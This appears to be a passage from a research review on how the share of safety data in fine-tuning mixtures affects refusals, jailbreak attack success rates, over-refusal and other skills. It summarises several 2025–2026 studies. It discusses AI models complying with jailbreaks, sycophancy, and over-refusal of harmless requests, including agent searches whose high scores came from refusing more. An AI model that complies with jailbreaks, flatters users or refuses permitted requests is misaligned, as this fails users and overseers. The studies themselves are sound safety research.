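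Fitting the law starts with training a model on equal amounts of every dataset. Each further run changes one dataset to a third, half, twice or three times its original size, so three datasets take 13 runs in total. This gives five loss measurements per dataset to fit its five coefficients, which leaves almost nothing to check the formula against. The amount of other data stays constant while a dataset's own amount varies, so the measurements can show how much the other data help at one amount, but not how that help grows as their amount increases.

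The fitted transfer was very small. With the coefficients reported for Llama 3.2-3B, 1.32 million tokens of mathematics and code count as about 340 tokens of general instruction data, so a dataset's predicted loss depends almost entirely on its own size. The transfer term also cannot be negative, so the formula can represent safety data harming another ability only when the safety data displace that ability's data in the mixture.

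Li, Liu and Xing compared the method with a grid of 21 mixtures of instruction, mathematics and code data, using four models and three data budgets. The mixtures it chose gave a perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, that was on average only 0.66% above the best in the grid. The best proportions changed with the budget, which is evidence against reusing one safety share for datasets of different sizes.

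They also applied the law to Tülu 3, which they divided into six categories, including safety. Keeping the total number of tokens fixed, they compared the mixture the law predicted with three others: the original proportions, equal tokens per category and equal examples per category. The predicted mixture gave the lowest average perplexity for all three models. To measure safety, they averaged scores on ToxiGen, a hate-speech detection test, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Neither test measures how often a model fulfils harmful requests.

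| Mixture for Llama 3.1-70B | Perplexity on safety data | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Original proportions | 2.21 | 47.4 |
| Equal tokens | 2.31 | 49.0 |
| Equal examples | 2.38 | 51.8 |
| Fitted law | 2.23 | 52.7 |

The original proportions gave the lowest perplexity on safety data and the lowest safety score. Equal numbers of examples gave the highest perplexity and the second-highest safety score. A developer who chose the mixture with the lowest loss on safety data would have picked the one with the worst safety score of the four.

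The same model shows a similar mismatch for precise instructions, such as a request for an answer of a set length. The law's mixture lowered perplexity on that category from 2.17 to 2.06, but the score on IFEval, which tests this ability, fell from 65.3 to 51.2. Li, Liu and Xing suggest that the model overfitted because the law's mixture required more tokens from the category than it contained, so they had to repeat examples. Safety datasets are often small too, so following a law that predicts a larger safety share is best could cause the same problem.

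### Help in one direction and harm in the other

In *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, Siboni and Rostami (2026) measured transfer between types of fine-tuning data in 751 runs. They generated eight types of task from the same neuroscience papers, including definitions, multiple-choice questions, multi-hop questions (which take several steps of reasoning) and critiques of research methods. Each run used 6,000 examples, split equally among the chosen types. They left the target type out of training and tested the model on it afterwards, so any gain had to come from the other types.

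They fitted a linear model to the accuracy on each target T:

accuracy = μ + Σ_S β_S z_S

where z_S is 1 if the mixture includes type S and 0 if it does not, and β_S is the effect of including it. The model covers which types to include but not their proportions, so it is not a mixing law in the full sense. None of the eight types was safety data.

The effect of one data type on another often differed from the reverse effect. In Qwen3-32B, replacing an average type with definitions raised accuracy on multi-hop questions by 5.3 percentage points, while replacing an average type with multi-hop questions lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.2 points. The two effects differed measurably in 14 of the 28 pairs of types, and in three pairs they had opposite signs. Results were similar in Mistral-24B, a model from another family.

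A single type of data could also cancel the benefit of the rest. Qwen3-32B answered 20% of the multi-hop questions correctly before fine-tuning and only 22% after training on all the other types equally. Siboni and Rostami used their model to choose three types to drop, including the critiques, and accuracy rose to 34%. They recorded the model's predictions for new mixtures before running them, and the errors were less than half those of a baseline that ignored the mixture.

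If safety data behave similarly, they could hurt performance on mathematics even while mathematics data improved safety, or the reverse. Unlike BiMix and the fine-tuning law of Li, Liu and Xing, the exponential law can represent both cases, because it has a separate coefficient for each direction and either can be positive or negative.

### From loss to benchmark scores

Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, designed their law, CAMEL, for mid-training. They noticed that a larger model does not improve evenly on everything. Moving from a small model to a large one reduced the loss on knowledge data 4.3 times as much as moving to a medium one, but for mathematics the ratio was only 2.4. They concluded that the model divides its capacity differently as it grows, and they put the mixture and the size into the same term:

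L = C + Σᵢ Kᵢ / (qᵢ^αᵢ M^βᵢ)

M is the size of the model, and qᵢ is the share of a hidden component i, such as factual recall, which several datasets can supply in different amounts. The constants Kᵢ, αᵢ and βᵢ describe how much each component contributes to the loss and how quickly that contribution shrinks as the data and the model grow.

They then convert losses into benchmark scores with a second formula:

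score = C + A / (1 + exp(Σⱼ wⱼ Lⱼ + B))

This is an S-shaped function of a weighted sum of losses on many validation sets. Fitting it takes little computation, because every checkpoint of a training run provides both losses and scores. Li, Gu and Zhang fitted it to 14 benchmarks with low error. They also found that, for a fixed amount of computation, it was best to test most mixtures on the smallest and largest of the small models and few on those in between.

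They used the two formulas to choose a mixture for a model with 55 billion parameters, 1.2 billion of them active for any one token. With this mixture, the model's weighted average score on seven benchmarks was 0.532, compared with 0.526 for the mixture chosen with the law of Shukor and colleagues, 0.519 for the one chosen with the exponential law and 0.496 for the best mixture designed by people. The developer has to supply the weights for the benchmarks, so people still decide the exchange rate between them. The training data were English, Chinese, code, mathematics and knowledge, with no separate safety dataset.

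### No law for refusal

No published mixing law appears to predict refusal rates, attack success rates or over-refusal. The closest is from Li, Liu and Xing, but it predicts loss on safety data, and their safety score covers hate speech and falsehoods.

In *CAUSALMIX*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also included safety data, as one of five categories in the mixture ("Safety & Non-Compliance"). They trained 512 models with 0.5 billion parameters, each on 100,000 examples from Tülu 3. They estimated how the logarithm of each category's share affects downstream performance, letting the effect depend on the quality and difficulty of the available data. With 400,000 training examples, their best mixture for the small model averaged 33.4 across the benchmarks, compared with 32.6 for the law of Li, Liu and Xing and 26.8 for RegMix. The method optimizes overall performance, so it recommends a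 single mixture and doesn't predict how refusals change with the safety share.

A developer could build a safety law from these parts by using RegMix's regression to predict the ASR. Another option is to follow Li, Gu and Zhang and fit the ASR to several losses, such as those on refusals and on benign counterparts. This would work only if the losses of small models carry enough information about refusal. A smooth formula would also fail if refusal changes abruptly as the safety share grows.

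Measurement noise is another obstacle to fitting a law for ASR. If a model fulfils 10% of harmful requests, a test with 400 requests, the size of HarmBench, has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. Such a test would rank two mixtures with true rates of 10% and 12% in the wrong order almost one time in five, if the errors are independent. Loss is less noisy because it averages over every token of the held-out answers. A law for ASR would therefore probably need larger tests or more runs per mixture than the 10 to 20 runs that were enough for loss.

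## The case that the safety share can be searched like any other weight

Four systems from 2025 and 2026 include safety among the targets of a mixture search and let an algorithm or an AI agent set the share of safety data. All four rest on the premise that if a developer can measure how safe a model is after training on a mixture, a search can raise or lower the safety share in response. AutoMixAlign uses training losses, while MOSAIC, A3 and ReSI fine-tune a model, test its behavior and have an agent revise the mixture.

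### AutoMixAlign

Corrado and colleagues first train a specialist model on each dataset alone, using DPO, and record its loss on every pair in that dataset. They then train one general model on all the datasets and compare its loss on each pair with the recorded one. The difference is an excess loss, as in DoReMi, except that each dataset has its own specialist as the standard and the weights change during the main run. The objective is

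min over θ, max over k: Σᵢ kᵢ · average over z in dataset i of max{L(θ, z) − L(θᵢ, z), 0}

Here z is one preference pair, θ is the parameters of the general model, and θᵢ is those of the specialist on dataset i. The clipped excess loss is the general model's loss minus the specialist's, with negative differences replaced by zero. Suppose the specialist's losses on three safety pairs are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, and the general model's are 0.08, 0.25 and 0.30. The clipped excess losses are then 0, 0.05 and 0. The algorithm uses them to update the parameters as well as the weights, so only the second pair still affects the model.

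The sampling version updates the weights much as DoReMi does, but it divides eᵢ, the average clipped excess loss on the pairs from dataset i, by the dataset's current weight qᵢ:

qᵢ′ = qᵢ · exp(eᵢ / qᵢ)

The division makes up for low-weight datasets appearing in fewer batches. Once the model has learned the safety pairs, their eᵢ is zero and their weight stays the same, while the weights of unfinished datasets grow. The safety share therefore shrinks when the algorithm rescales the weights to add up to one.

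The safety share cannot shrink to zero, however, because the algorithm also uses a smoothing constant c. Corrado and colleagues set it to 0.1, which keeps the safety share at or above 5% with two datasets and 3.3% with three. This setting would rule out a share as low as SK Telecom's. The minimum takes some computation but changes the model little, because pairs the model has already learned have no effect on the update.

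To test helpfulness and harmlessness, Corrado and colleagues started from Zephyr 7B, an open model that had gone through SFT only. They combined UltraFeedback, a general set of preference pairs, with PKU-SafeRLHF, whose labels mark the less harmful of two answers. They measured helpfulness with IFEval and AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares the answers with a reference model's. They measured harmlessness as the percentage of non-toxic responses to ToxiGen prompts.

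| Model | IFEval | AlpacaEval | ToxiGen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 35.30 | 8.64 | 51.60 | 31.85 |
| Specialist on general pairs | 42.51 | 17.59 | 36.10 | 32.07 |
| Specialist on safety pairs | 29.02 | 6.66 | 100.00 | 45.23 |
| Pooled data | 41.22 | 6.90 | 99.99 | 49.37 |
| Equal sampling from both datasets | 44.18 | 15.51 | 99.93 | 53.21 |
| Average of the two specialists' parameters | 39.37 | 12.21 | 99.96 | 50.51 |
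| AutoMixAlign, loss weights | 44.55 | 16.21 | 99.74 | 53.50 |
| AutoMixAlign, sampling | 44.55 | 16.88 | 99.99 | 53.81 |

Every model that learned from the safety pairs scored above 99.7 on ToxiGen, whatever the proportions, so this safety test does not distinguish the mixtures. The differences between their average scores come from the two helpfulness tests. The best version of AutoMixAlign beat equal sampling by 0.6 points on average. Its 0.37-point lead on IFEval amounts to two of the 541 prompts. Corrado and colleagues evaluated only one model per method, so a lead this small could be due to chance.

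The test also did not measure over-refusal. Both helpfulness tests consist of ordinary requests, which would show a general loss of quality but not a habit of refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous.

The case for searching is stronger in the experiment with three tasks, which combined conversation data from Chatbot Arena, coding data and the same safety data. Equal sampling had beaten pooling in the first experiment, 53.2 to 49.4, but it lost here, 45.0 to 51.0, mainly because its coding scores collapsed. Neither simple rule did well in both experiments, while AutoMixAlign had the highest average in both, with 54.4 for loss weights and 53.2 for sampling in the second. But the loss-weight version also had the lowest ToxiGen score of any mixture in that experiment, 95.9, so a search can raise the average over five benchmarks while giving up a little safety.

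Corrado and colleagues also tested whether the weights have to change during training. They took the average weights from an AutoMixAlign run and kept them fixed in a new run, as DoReMi would. The sampling version's average score fell from 53.2 to 50.7, but the loss-weight version's fell only from 54.4 to 54.1. Removing the clipping lowered both versions' scores by almost 2 points and pushed one coding score below that of the starting model. In the unclipped sampling run, the model's loss on the coding data fell below the specialist's within half a pass through the data, and they attribute the lower coding score to overfitting.

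ToxiGen scores drop when the safety data have too little influence. In one test, Corrado and colleagues used 10,000 safety pairs and ten copies of a small coding dataset, treating each copy as a separate task. The loss-weight version draws equally from all 11 tasks, so it trained on only about 1,136 safety pairs per epoch, and its non-toxic rate never exceeded 90%. The sampling version shifted towards the safety data, and its rate quickly came close to 100%. With parameter averaging, the merged model scored 99.96 when the safety specialist had half the weight, but 78.2 when it had a quarter. A developer who used MergeMix to set the safety share would rely on merged models like these, but Corrado and colleagues did not train a model on a mixture with 25% safety data to check whether it would score as low.

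AutoMixAlign takes about as many training steps as two ordinary DPO runs, one for all the specialists combined and one for the general model. Testing a dozen mixtures would take far more. But Corrado and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to SFT, the stage when most developers add refusals.

### MOSAIC

Over-refusal is one of the targets in *MOSAIC* (Dou and Yang, 2026), which fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished assistant, on three kinds of data: multi-turn safety conversations, harmless requests close to the boundary of what a model should refuse, and instructions with requirements that a program can check. The budget was five runs of one million tokens each, and every run started from the original model, not from the result of an earlier run.

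After each run, the system tests the model on the three targets and scores each response from 1 to 5 based on yes-or-no checks. It groups the test prompts into slices, for example by how close a harmless request is to the boundary, and reports the average score, failure rate and most common kinds of failure for each slice. An AI agent reads these reports along with all earlier mixtures and results, then sets the next mixture. It can change the share of each dataset, the weights of groups of examples within a dataset, and the kinds of failure to concentrate on.

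| Run | Safety / boundary / instruction data | Safety score | Boundary score | Instruction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | none | 2.76 | 4.67 | 3.43 |
| 1 | 50% / 30% / 20% | 3.23 | 3.64 | 3.53 |
| 2 | 40% / 40% / 20% | 3.39 | 3.80 | 3.57 |
| 3 | 35% / 45% / 20% | 4.46 | 4.33 | 3.70 |
| 4 | 35% / 45% / 20% | 3.97 | 4.30 | 3.58 |
| 5 | 35% / 45% / 20% | 4.67 | 4.41 | 3.65 |

The first run raised the safety score but made the model much worse on harmless requests, so the agent replaced some of the safety data with boundary data. By the third run, the safety share had dropped from 50% to 35%, and the safety score was higher. The search could find this improvement because a lower safety share does not always make the model less safe.

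However, the agent kept instruction data at 20% in every run. SK Telecom counts boundary data as safety data, so by its definition the safety share was always 80%. The agent searched only the balance between harmful requests and similar harmless requests within that 80%.

The last three runs used the same shares, but their safety scores were 4.46, 3.97 and 4.67. That spread of 0.7 points is more than four times the 0.16 gain from the first change of shares. Dou and Yang attribute it to the choice of examples within each dataset. In the fourth run, the agent concentrated on the hardest harmless requests, and all three scores fell. It then narrowed its focus and added back some easier safety conversations, and the scores recovered. This explanation is plausible, but each setting was run only once, so some of the spread may be ordinary variation between training runs.

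Dou and Yang then compared the model from the fifth run with one trained on a random mixture of the same total size, using tests not used in the search. The ASR below is averaged over three tests (X-Teaming, ActorAttack and Crescendo), and the over-refusal rate over four, including XSTest and OR-Bench.

| Model | Average ASR | Average over-refusal | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 72.7% | 6.7% | 74.7 |
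| Random mixture | 13.2% | 24.7% | 47.3 |
| MOSAIC, fifth run | 34.7% | 6.0% | 78.2 |

The model trained on the random mixture had a lower ASR than MOSAIC's on all three tests, but it refused about four times as many harmless requests and followed instructions much less reliably. MOSAIC halved the ASR without increasing over-refusal, but its ASR on Crescendo was still 63%. Neither model beats the other on every measure, so both are on the Pareto frontier. A developer who cared only about resisting attacks would choose the random mixture.

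The comparison is weak evidence that an agent is better than a simpler search. If the random baseline drew evenly from the pooled data, about 79% of its examples would have been safety conversations, because they make up that share of the pool. MOSAIC's advantage would then be over a mixture with a very high safety share, which a developer could also have avoided by trying 35% by hand. Dou and Yang list the weak baseline, the single base model and the small number of runs as limitations. They suggest comparisons with random search and with Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier results to choose the next trial. All five runs together took about 2.2 hours on four graphics processors, so repeating the search would take little compute.

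### A3

MOSAIC's agent had to weigh three scores against one another, whereas in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) the developer sets limits. *A3* describes an agent that repairs a specific fault in a finished model, starting from a single example of the unwanted behaviour. Zhang, Sleight and Benton tested it on three faults: sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), political bias, and compliance with one family of jailbreaks. Only the third involves refusing harmful requests.

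The agent first generates the data. It proposes categories of request that might trigger the fault, writes 20 harmful requests and 20 benign counterparts for each, and uses the results to propose more categories. Ten rounds give roughly 50 to 60 categories, or more than 1,000 harmful requests and as many benign ones. The agent holds back a tenth of the categories, chosen to differ from the others, to test whether the repair also works on requests unlike those in training.

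A second agent then runs up to 30 fine-tuning experiments, setting the weight of every category, the share of general data and training settings such as the learning rate in each. It looks for the model that refuses the fewest benign requests, among those that show the fault in fewer than 5% of harmful cases and whose scores on capability benchmarks fall by no more than 1%.

Zhang and colleagues tested A3 mainly on Qwen-2.5-7B Instruct. On the held-back categories for sycophancy, the model was sycophantic in 5.3% of cases, slightly above the 5% limit, and wrongly defensive in 1.1% of benign ones. On a separate sycophancy benchmark, the rate fell from 68% to 42%, with almost no change on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. For the jailbreak fault, they compared A3 with a method that generates ten times as many requests as needed and keeps the tenth that the model handles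 worst. That method left failure rates of 12.7% on the held-back categories and 19% on the validation set, both far above the limit.

They also compared A3 with random mixtures of 15% general data and 85% generated data. The proportion of harmful requests within the generated data varied from 10% to 90%, while the share of general data and the training settings stayed fixed. A3 could change all three, so its advantage over the random mixtures cannot be credited to the proportions alone.

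The experiment on Llama-3.1-8B Instruct shows how much the right share can depend on the model. With the settings that suited Qwen, the random mixtures cut Llama's MMLU-Pro score from 46% to 12%. The agent then gave 85% of the training budget to general data, which left 15% for repairing the fault. It stayed within the limit on capability loss, but the repair was much weaker, with the sycophancy rate falling by more than 2% and the rate of wrong defensiveness by 6%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weaker result mainly to the agent's large allocation to general data.

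The limit on capability loss held the safety share down to 15%. A search guided only by the failure rate would have had no reason to choose that share. Since the agent could also change the learning rate, it is not clear whether the low share was necessary or just the first solution it found. Based on this run, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding safety data to the general post-training data from the start, because continuing to train a finished model makes it more likely to forget other skills.

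### ReSI

*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeats the whole process several times on the same model. Each round starts by using three automated testing tools to collect harmful requests that the current model fulfils. These requests become the new safety data. The system then chooses among several training methods and among mixtures of new safety data, safety data from earlier rounds and general data.

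The system first runs a short pilot for each combination of data source and training method, training on 512 successful requests with at most 128 parameter updates for the SFT methods. It ranks the pilots by how much they reduce the ASR on 128 held-out requests, and up to two go on to full-scale training. The pilots use only safety data, so they compare sources and methods but give no information about the best safety share.

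The share can change only at full scale, through fixed rules. A new model must have a lower ASR than the current model, and its rates of benign compliance (answering harmless requests in full) and instruction following can be at most three points below the original model's. If benign compliance falls too far, the system adds a benign counterpart for each harmful request and can then draw the benign ones two or three times as often. If instruction following falls too far, it sets general data to 15% or 20% of the mixture, or halves either the learning rate or the number of updates. If the safety gain is small, it adds a second source of harmful requests. Each branch allows three revisions per training phase.

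After SFT, the system can continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and learns from a score for each. Safe answers to harmful requests receive a reward. Answers to benign requests receive one only if they are both safe and complete, so a model that refuses everything gets no reward on benign requests.

The four models ended up with different mixtures. The table gives the proportions in the last SFT stage of each selected model, along with its ASR on WildJailbreak and benign compliance on XSTest before and after the whole process.

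| Model | Harmful / benign / general requests | ASR before and after | Benign compliance before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 50% / 50% / 0% | 11.05%, 0.45% | 96.0%, 98.8% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 67% / 33% / 0% | 85.15%, 2.60% | 96.0%, 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28% / 52% / 20% | 35.15%, 0.70% | 96.4%, 98.4% |
| Safin-1 | 47% / 38% / 15% | 2.10%, 0.35% | 88.4%, 85.6% |

Proportions also changed between rounds for the same model. DeepSeek's first two rounds used 65% harmful, 15% benign and 20% general requests, and its third round used more benign requests than harmful ones. Qwen's first round was 78% harmful and 22% benign. If one fixed ratio had been best for every model and round, the system had many chances to find it through feedback.

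These differences are weaker evidence than they look because the models were also trained with different methods. Qwen and Ministral learned during SFT to criticize answers and judge whether they were safe, while DeepSeek and Safin learned from example answers, as in A3. General data appear only in the second pair, at the two values the rules suggest. The system did not try 5% or 40%, so its results don't show whether 15% or 20% was the best share of general data or just one that passed the gate. Qwen and Ministral also went through reinforcement learning after SFT, which may account for much of their improvement.

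Zheng and colleagues ran A3 on the same four models, and on each one ReSI had a lower ASR on WildJailbreak and higher benign compliance. On Ministral, for example, A3 had an ASR of 20.4% with 90.4% compliance, while ReSI had 2.6% with 93.2%. ReSI also did better on X-Teaming, a test outside its training sources, where the average ASR across the four models fell from 86% to 31%. The capability results were mixed. Ministral lost five points on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and all four models lost a little on IFEval.

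Part of this evidence comes from tests that the search had already used. The gate checks benign compliance on 50 XSTest requests and instruction following on 50 IFEval prompts, and both sets overlap with the final tests. The sets are also small enough that sampling error could change the gate's result, since it allows one extra refusal among 50 requests but not two. The attack success rate counts only responses that the judge scores 5 on a scale of 1 to 5, meaning full compliance. A response that contains some prohibited content but stops short of full compliance scores 4 and counts as safe.

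Zheng and colleagues trace one Qwen recipe that behaved differently at full scale than in the pilot. In the pilot, the model fulfilled 16% of the harmful requests on H-CoT, a difficult safety test. After full training on about four times as much data, it fulfilled 26% and failed the gate on instruction following. Reinforcement learning then lowered the rate to 4% and restored enough instruction following to pass. The full run also changed the balance of harmful and benign requests and the number of updates, so scale may not explain the difference. Still, the pilot's result would have been a poor forecast of the full run.

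### Choosing the data alone

In MOSAIC, A3 and ReSI, the agent could change more than the dataset shares. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner from August 2026, isolates the choice of data but not the share. It had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, without letting it change the training method. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and any that raised over-refusal failed automatically. The best used about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on an automated behaviour audit, against 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. Choosing the data helped much less in a separate experiment on sycophancy in a model with 2 billion parameters. With ordinary SFT and a free choice of data, the agent closed 4.5% of the gap to a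 perfect score, compared with 26.4% when it could also change the training method.

### A single trade-off line

Searching for the best safety share is only worthwhile if some mixtures are better than others on safety and helpfulness together. If every gain in one comes with a fixed loss in the other, the search only moves the model along a line, and the developer might as well pick a point by hand. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, found such a linear trade-off in models that use tools.

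Plaut used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks with simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky if the agent acts carelessly. In one, a user asks for a larger dose of a patient's medicine without saying how large, and a careless agent picks a number. A judge model scores each attempt from 0 to 3 on safety and on helpfulness separately. Plaut trained four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with DPO on safety alone, on helpfulness alone, on one after the other in both orders, and on both at once.

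Across all of these, the change in helpfulness fell linearly as the change in safety rose (R² = 0.77). Training on both at once gave another point on the same line. The order of training also affected the result. When helpfulness training followed safety training, the model kept 84% of its safety gain, but when safety training came second, it kept almost none of its helpfulness gain. A mixture specifies proportions but not order, so a search over shares would miss this effect.

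One reply to the evidence from the four systems is that Plaut never varied the proportions of safety and helpfulness pairs. For the joint runs, Plaut averaged each attempt's safety and helpfulness scores and kept only pairs of attempts whose averages differed by at least 2. Since the two scores sum to at most 6, the worse attempt in a pair could total at most 2, and the better one had to total at least 4. Attempts that totaled 3 therefore never entered the joint training data. This excluded flat refusals that scored 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, as they typically do, and attempts that completed the task but scored 0 for safety and 3 for helpfulness.

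The model therefore never saw a direct comparison between refusing a task and completing it with care, which would teach it to do both. Separate safety and helpfulness pairs would have included that comparison, but also pairs that contradict one another, since helpfulness pairs rank the reckless attempt above the refusal and safety pairs rank the refusal higher. The joint datasets were also much smaller, with 2,093 and 3,580 pairs compared with more than 10,000 for either goal alone. Plaut trained on them for three epochs instead of one to compensate, and acknowledges that too little data may explain the result.

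Some models in Plaut's data are both safe and helpful. GPT-5.1 scored about 2.5 out of 3 on both measures with one judge, whereas the four models before training scored between 1.4 and 1.7 for safety. These four often guessed when they could have asked the user or looked up the missing detail, and asking first usually earns full marks for safety and 2 out of 3 for helpfulness. The line therefore doesn't limit what a model can do, although it may limit what DPO can reach from these starting points.

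Some searches also improved safety and helpfulness together. MOSAIC's final model had a lower ASR than the original model on all three tests, lower over-refusal on three of four, and a higher IFEval score. ReSI lowered the ASR of Qwen and DeepSeek while raising their benign compliance by 2 to 3 points. But Ministral and Safin each lost 2.8 points of compliance, so the trade-off remained for some models.

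The improvements did not come from the safety share alone. Both systems also trained on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and ReSI's reinforcement learning rewarded full answers to them. The limit on over-refusal matters just as much. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues let agents spend seven days reducing ten kinds of failure in a 32-billion-parameter model. Of the 73 submissions that failed the checks, 69 had raised over-refusal. The highest-scoring submission, at 48.0, was one of these 69, while the best that passed scored 21.6. Without this check, a search would have reported more than twice the safety gain for a model that refused more harmless requests.

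The four systems worked with requests to a chat assistant, and a developer can easily write a benign counterpart to such a request by replacing the harmful part. In Plaut's tasks, the request is usually legitimate already, and the danger lies in how the agent carries it out. The equivalent data would pair tasks in which the agent should act at once with similar ones in which it should ask first. No one has tested whether a search over the proportions of such data would give results off Plaut's line.

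## The case that a small fixed share is enough

The argument against searching for a safety share is that safety rises steeply over the first few hundred or few thousand safety examples and then levels off, while scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge stay about the same at any share.

If that is right, the differences between mixtures could easily be smaller than the random variation between training runs. When the Allen Institute for AI trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 three times in 2024, changing only the random seed, the average benchmark score ranged from 70.0 to 72.6. A developer who gained one point from a new mixture could not tell whether the mixture or the seed had caused it. Picking a small share once would save computation that could be used for something else.

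### The first few hundred examples

Bianchi and colleagues provided the original evidence in 2023. They took 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers, rewrote them as instructions and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write safe responses, mostly refusals. They added up to 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 general instructions and used the mixtures to train LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B, none of which had been instruction-tuned before. A separate model scored the harmfulness of each response from 0 to 4.

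With no safety data, 44 of the first 50 responses from LLaMA 7B to malicious instructions were unsafe. Harmfulness began to fall with just 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 examples, a safety share of 2.4% to 4.8%, reduced it substantially. The other two models showed a similar pattern. The tests used plainly worded requests, though, so they do not show whether a few hundred examples also protect against jailbreaks.

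Meta had a similar experience that year with Llama 2-Chat. After a few thousand written demonstrations, the model's safe responses were often more detailed than those of the average human annotator, so Meta stopped collecting demonstrations and moved to reinforcement learning. It then tested how much safety data reinforcement learning needed. It kept about 900,000 general samples in every run and added 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of a pool of about 100,000 safety samples. Safety data thus made up 0%, or roughly 0.1%, 1%, 3%, 5% or 10%, of the total.

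The average safety score, from a model trained on human preferences, rose significantly as the share of safety data grew. The worst responses disappeared only gradually, so the average can level off early even when more safety data would still remove rare failures. On one prompt Meta published, a request for spicy jokes for a comedy roast, the safety score was 0.18 at a share of 1% and 0.91 at 3%, though a single prompt cannot establish the shape of the whole curve.

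### Effects on other skills

General abilities hardly changed in either study. Bianchi and colleagues tested LLaMA 7B on reading comprehension, elementary science and physical common sense. However many safety examples they used, each score stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the score without them. Meta found that average helpfulness stayed constant up to the full 100,000 safety samples, and suggested this was because of the large amount of general data.

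The Allen Institute tested the same idea by retraining the 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 without its 111,000 safety examples, about 12% of the SFT data. The average over six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7. None of the other eleven benchmarks changed by more than 1.9 points, and their average fell from 57.1 to 56.5. The safety data had therefore not been lowering overall performance on other skills. The institute called its safety data "generally orthogonal" to the other datasets, meaning that each affected only its own skills.

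This is good evidence that a developer who builds an assistant from a large, varied mixture can add safety data with little loss in the abilities these benchmarks measure. But the benchmarks do not include harmless requests that sound dangerous.

### Over-refusal

Bianchi and colleagues also gave their models 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest, and found that exaggerated caution increased with the number of safety examples used in training. The model trained with 2,000 safety examples responded to more than half of the prompts with exaggerated caution, although its three benchmark scores were still within 0.4 points of the original ones.

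A search that chose among these mixtures by harmfulness and the three benchmarks could have picked a model that refused to explain how to kill weeds, because the benchmark scores would not have counted against adding more safety data. A fixed share of 3% would have been the better choice. If the search had also measured over-refusal, it could have optimized a real tradeoff between 500 and 2,000 safety examples.

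Meta's results have the same split. False refusals on ordinary prompts were very rare, at most 0.05%, or eight responses. On 210 borderline prompts, such as a request for a recipe for a sweet called Christmas crack, the rate rose from 15% to 27% as Meta added safety data. That increase is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. But the rate was never below 15%, so the amount of safety data accounts for less than half of the refusals at the highest rate. In one published example, the user told the model to play a woman who considered pineapple on pizza an abomination, then invited her out for a slice. With half of the safety data, the model accepted happily. With all of it, the model declined and objected to the word "abomination", and its helpfulness score fell from 0.81 to 0.04. The average over all prompts did not show this change.

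The Tülu 3 experiment provides much less evidence about over-refusal because the institute published only the six-test safety average for the model without safety data. Four of the six tests measure only whether the model refuses, so they cannot detect over-refusal. XSTest includes safe prompts, but its score pools them with unsafe ones. The full model scored 90.4% on XSTest, or about 43 mistakes on 450 prompts, so its over-refusal rate could be anywhere from zero to 17%, depending on how many of those mistakes were refusals of safe prompts. *Safety for Whom?* avoids this ambiguity by calculating over-refusal from the 250 safe prompts alone.

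After DPO and reinforcement learning, the same Tülu 3 model's six-test average had dropped from 93.1 to 85.5 while its XSTest score had risen to 93.3, which suggests a trade-off. The institute also reported that harmless prompts resembling harmful ones helped prevent over-refusal, so its 12% share does not consist only of plain refusals.

### Shares between the extremes

Removing a dataset gives only two points on the response curve. Tülu 3's safety score rose from 74.7 without the safety data to 93.1 with it. At a 3% share, the score would be about 79 if the rise were a straight line, but could already be 93 if it levelled off early. A small share is enough only in the second case, and the removal experiment is consistent with both.

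General data can contain refusals that nobody labelled as safety data, so the true share of safety data is also uncertain when a developer adds none. Bianchi and colleagues found that Guanaco, a model trained on a public collection of assistant conversations with no dedicated safety data, gave unsafe responses to 24 of 50 malicious instructions, compared with 44 for the LLaMA model trained on their own general data. The amount of safety data a developer has to add therefore depends on what the model already learns from the general data.

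In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) compared safety-data shares of 0%, 15% and 100%. They started from an 8-billion-parameter checkpoint of Aya 23, a multilingual model, and trained it in six languages, first with SFT and then with DPO. GPT-4 judged whether responses were harmful. To calculate a win rate, it also compared responses to 200 general prompts with those of the starting model. The table shows how far harmful responses fell relative to the starting model.

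| Safety share | Training examples | Fall in harmful responses, SFT | Win rate, SFT | Fall in harmful responses, DPO | Win rate, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60,000 | 41.4% | 70.0% | 39.2% | 70.7% |
| 15% | 35,457 | 56.6% | 67.4% | 54.7% | 71.0% |
| 100% | 5,457 | 64.4% | 64.8% | 68.2% | 75.0% |

A 15% share of safety data gave about two-thirds of the full benefit of safety data under SFT, and a little over half under DPO. Both figures are far above the 15% expected if the benefit grew in proportion to the share, so the first additions of safety data help more than later ones. However, the results do not favour stopping at 15%, because under DPO the model trained only on safety data had the fewest harmful responses and the highest win rate.

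The 15% mixture appears to consist of all 5,457 safety examples plus 30,000 general ones. If so, the models at 15% and 100% were trained on the same safety examples, and the general data made the 15% model less safe. Safety would then depend on more than the number of safety examples. Tülu 3 gives weaker evidence of the same effect. When the institute removed 100,000 general chat examples, the safety average rose from 93.1 to 95.2.

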